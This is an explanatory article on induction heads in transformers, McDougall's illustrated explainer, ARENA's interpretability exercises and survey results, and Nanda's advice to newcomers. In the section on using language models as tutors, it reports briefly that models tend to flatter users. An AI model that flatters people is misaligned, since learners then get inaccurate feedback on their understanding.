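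Induction heads have a clearer role in recalling items in order. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) found that removing heads with high induction scores impaired a model's recall of a sequence more than removing random heads did.

### What the diagram gets right and what it omits

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, concludes that induction is more complex in larger models but that the core principle is the same. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, which examines how Claude Haiku 3.5 predicts "Sally" at the end of "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt".

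Both steps of the diagram appear in the model. One set of heads moves information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where it becomes a feature for "the last token was Aunt". Another set of heads attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and copies the name.

The later heads look for a token that followed "Aunt", but they also look for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for such names from the keys of these heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". In a similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", the heads matched "Mary" with "the token after Mary" and also matched one aunt's name with another. The first match is the one in the diagram, and the second adds to the same attention score. The heads that carry "Aunt" to "Sally" also seem to choose their target partly by content, because a first name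 attends to a title before it. Kamath and colleagues did not study how position affects this choice.

The diagram has one head for each step, but this intervention covered roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When the researchers held the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed, they needed to disable fewer than half as many, so they suspect that later heads normally make up for the disabled ones. Jermyn and colleagues found broader evidence that models spread attention features across heads. When they tied each learned unit to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active units to reproduce a layer's output equally well. Luger and colleagues also suspect that some features are spread across heads, but wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example in a real language model.

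The diagram omits MLP layers, although they can matter as much as the induction head. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that in Pythia-70M, removing the strongest induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

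## How has the explainer been used to teach newcomers?

The comments under *Induction heads - illustrated* show beginners reading it alongside other material. One commenter had read the paper, watched a video and started the coding notebooks. They had already seen the finished diagram by itself, but needed the step-by-step version to get a feel for subspaces and composition. They also thought the post worked well on its own. Another commenter, who already knew something about transformer internals, understood the algorithm after a few minutes with the first diagram. A third said the diagram had made K-composition clear.

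One reader asked why the layer 0 head had both its query and its value at position 1. McDougall replied that the value should be at position 0, the same position as the key, and asked which diagram the reader meant.

In a chapter for the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, Demidov and Goswami call the walkthrough a key resource for understanding induction heads in depth. Demidov found Olsson and colleagues' paper easy to read except for the mechanism itself, which McDougall illustrates. But the chapter mistakenly attributes the induction head's role to the previous-token head, so their recommendation is weak evidence that the walkthrough taught them the mechanism.

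Researchers have also linked to McDougall's post in a February 2023 post on how a four-layer model completes Python docstrings, Variengien's post on common confusions, and a January 2024 post on computation in superposition. Variengien warns against the same switch between definitions that McDougall makes in his introduction, so a link isn't always an endorsement. The comments and links show that people found the post and thought it worth using or mentioning, but they don't show whether anyone learned from it. To measure that, someone would have to test readers before and after, ideally alongside a group that had read a different explanation.

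### McDougall's exercises and the ARENA course

Three sources recommend or draw on McDougall's coding exercises, which are separate from the post. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* refers beginners to his tutorial for a gentler and more structured introduction to the library. Poncini (2024), in *Transformer mechanistic interpretability*, credits the ARENA version of the exercises as one of three inspirations for a talk that covered induction heads. The learner who wrote *Find the induction heads in GPT-2* spent about eight hours on an exercise from another curriculum, most of it working through ARENA's material.

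ARENA is a course in machine learning engineering for people who want to work on AI safety. The course lasted six weeks in its second run, in 2023, and now takes four or five. Participants work in pairs through structured exercises at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that houses several AI safety organisations. After an optional week on neural networks, they spend one week on transformers and interpretability, one on reinforcement learning, and one on model evaluations, and finish with a week-long project.

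ARENA planned its ninth run for October and November 2026, with about 30 places. The outline listed "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" as a topic for the interpretability week. Neither the outline nor ARENA's reports on its two earlier 2026 runs mention McDougall's post, so they provide no evidence that it was assigned reading.

### What students do with induction heads

The induction exercises are in chapter 1.2, which has four sections. arena-in-12-weeks' *Introduction to mechanistic interpretability*, an unofficial companion lesson, describes what they contain.

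In the first section, students load GPT-2 Small into TransformerLens and look at its tokens, activations and attention patterns. The second section uses a two-layer model with twelve heads per layer and no MLPs. Its "shortformer" positional embeddings rule out the simple Q-composition circuit, leaving the K-composition circuit shown in the post's main diagram.

Students compare this model's loss on the two halves of a repeated random sequence. A lower loss on the second half shows that the model is using the prompt. At this stage, it is still a hypothesis that a previous-token head and an induction head are responsible, and the companion lesson has a question on the difference between these two claims.

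The hypothesis predicts where to look. If the repeated block has N tokens, the token at position i in the second copy first appeared at position i − N, and the token that followed it is one place later:

source = i − N + 1 = i − (N − 1)

In A B C A B C, N is 3, so the second A, at position 3, should attend to position 1, where B is. On a plot with a row for each position a head attends from and a column for each position it attends to, an induction head produces a diagonal stripe. For each of the 24 heads, students calculate the prefix-matching score, the average weight along this stripe. Heads 4 and 10 in layer 1 usually score high, and head 7 in layer 0 is a prominent previous-token head.

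The companion lesson suggests repeating the search with new random blocks, and then again with the second half shuffled, which should weaken the stripe. It also notes that on ordinary prose, head 4 in layer 1 can attend mainly to the first token.

A high score shows where a head attends, but not whether its output helps the prediction. The later sections therefore introduce hooks, which are functions that read or replace an activation while the model runs. Students can use a hook to ablate a head.

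They also use direct logit attribution, which measures how much each head adds to the logits. This is especially simple in a model without MLPs or normalisation, because the final residual stream is just the token embedding x_i plus the outputs h_i of the 24 heads. If W_U is the unembedding matrix, then:

logits at position i = x_i^T W_U + the sum of h_i^T W_U over all heads

An induction head that predicts B should add a large positive number to B's logit. The previous-token head may add almost nothing directly, even though the circuit depends on it, because it works by changing the induction head's keys. Ablation can reveal this indirect effect that attribution would miss.

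The last step is to reverse-engineer the QK and OV circuits from the weights. For the circuit in McDougall's diagram, three matrix products are enough to check the main steps. W_E contains the token embeddings and W_pos the positional embeddings, with one row for each token or position.

| Step | Product | If the diagram is right, the largest entry in each row is |
|---|---|---|
| The layer 0 head attends one place back | W_pos W_QK W_pos^T | at the previous position, among those the head can see |
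| The layer 1 head matches its token with "I follow A" | W_E W_QK W_OV^T W_E^T | on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same |
| The layer 1 head copies what it attends to | W_E W_OV W_U | on the diagonal, where a token raises its own logit |

The second row expresses K-composition as a product of weights, with W_QK from the layer 1 head and W_OV from the layer 0 head. These products apply to every pair of tokens, whereas an attention plot shows what a head did on one text. *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, another unofficial guide, treats attention patterns as clues, attribution as a measure of contribution, and weights as the mechanism.

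### How McDougall writes exercises

McDougall has described how he turns research into teaching exercises, using three other ARENA topics as examples: indirect object identification (the "Mary and John" task), superposition and function vectors. His account doesn't cover the induction exercises or the post.

He prefers to start from existing code, such as a demonstration notebook. He then reproduces the main results, which took one intense weekend for each of these three topics, and writes himself explanations of whatever he doesn't understand. After that, he goes back through the notebook as if he were a student. He is likely to turn the places where he got stuck into hints, and he keeps the diagrams that helped him.

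To teach function vectors, McDougall first had students extract a vector in one run of the model and insert it in another. He then realised that the software could do both in a single run, and drew a diagram to work out how the two approaches differed. He added the diagram to the course, along with a new exercise in which students combine the two steps.

McDougall also tries to make each exercise test one idea. When he reproduced the research on indirect object identification, he wrote many versions of path patching, a technique for changing the information that travels along a particular route through the model. Some became complicated, so students begin with the simplest, which patches the path from one component straight to the final residual stream. He likes to end a section with a satisfying result, such as a plot or text from a language model, because passing a test is less rewarding.

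McDougall credits others for some of ARENA's material. Several sections of the transformer chapter developed from Nanda's notebooks, and most of the first chapter builds on exercises from an earlier bootcamp called MLAB.

### What ARENA's participants report

ARENA asks participants to rate their own skills out of ten at the start and end of the course. It published the averages for January–February 2026 and later those for May–June.

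| | January–February 2026 | May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants surveyed | 29 | 26 |
| Confidence in mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.3 |
| Confidence in identifying circuits | 4.2 to 8.7 | 4.3 to 7.9 |
| Estimated time to learn the week's material alone | 3.2 weeks | 2.4 weeks |

The gains are large, but they are gains in self-rated confidence, and ARENA had no comparison group. When ARENA asked participants at the end how accurate their first ratings had been, roughly equal numbers in the earlier group thought they had been too high, too low and about right, while most of the later group thought they had been broadly accurate. The interpretability week also covers indirect object identification, superposition, linear probes and several other topics, so the averages don't measure how much anyone learned from the induction exercises.

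Interpretability was the most popular week in May–June, when 9 of the 26 participants chose it as their favourite. Several found the pace too intense, and some said they and others got only about halfway through the material. One asked whether ARENA should emphasise mechanistic interpretability less because the industry's priorities were changing.

Six people finished that run with full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, but all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of being at ARENA or in its shared office. One participant thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, more than learning it faster.

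### Nanda's advice to newcomers

In December 2022, Nanda recommended McDougall's tutorials on TransformerLens and induction heads to people starting in the field. He suggested they work through the exercises, compare their results with the answers, and check that they understood 80% of the solutions. McDougall hadn't yet published the illustrated post, so the recommendation was only for the tutorials.

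Nanda thought beginners should spend at least a third of their time writing code and experimenting with models. He also told them always to check whether induction, copying or skip-trigrams could explain a model's behaviour, because in his experience the most common mistake among junior researchers was to find an elaborate explanation and miss a simple one.

By September 2025, he was advising newcomers to spend no more than a month on the basics before starting small research projects. He called ARENA's chapter 1.2 essential, but told readers to prioritise its first three sections, which he described as covering tooling, direct observation and patching (replacing activations to see what changes). This leaves the analysis of weights for last, so a beginner who follows his advice will find induction heads and intervene on them, but may start research without having traced the circuit through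 W_QK and W_OV, the matrices McDougall introduces in the post.

Nanda had become pessimistic about ambitious reverse engineering, the attempt to work out a model's algorithms in full, and preferred more pragmatic research. This change fits his decision to put the first three sections first, though he didn't give it as his reason. He still thought linear algebra was by far the most valuable mathematics to learn, and he highly recommended giving Elhage and colleagues' 2021 paper to a language model and asking it for exercises on how transformers work internally. ARENA's outline for its ninth run includes both induction heads and "Pragmatic Interpretability".

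Nanda recommended language models as tutors more generally. He thought they were often better than novices at the subject, though rarely better than experts, and he expected his specific tips to go out of date fast. He suggested that learners explain an idea to the model in their own words and ask for criticism. Because models tend to flatter the user, he advised pretending that somebody else had written the explanation. For an important answer, he would ask a second model to look for mistakes. McDougall drew his diagrams because people can feel that they understand induction heads when they don't, and having to explain each step to a model could help with that problem too.

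### Links with MATS

Nanda is also a mentor at MATS, a research training programme for newcomers to AI safety that was formerly called SERI MATS. His 2025 advice recommends ARENA and invites readers to apply to work with him at MATS. McDougall did a project in the programme with Arthur Conmy, under Nanda's mentorship, and presents work from it in *SERI MATS 2023 Streamlit pages*.

The two programmes have other connections, though none of them shows that MATS assigned the illustrated post. ARENA held its second run in the London offices that SERI MATS was using at the time, partly so that participants could talk to people doing AI safety research. Some ARENA alumni have since become MATS scholars, and Matthew Wearden of MATS gave a careers talk during the May–June 2026 run.
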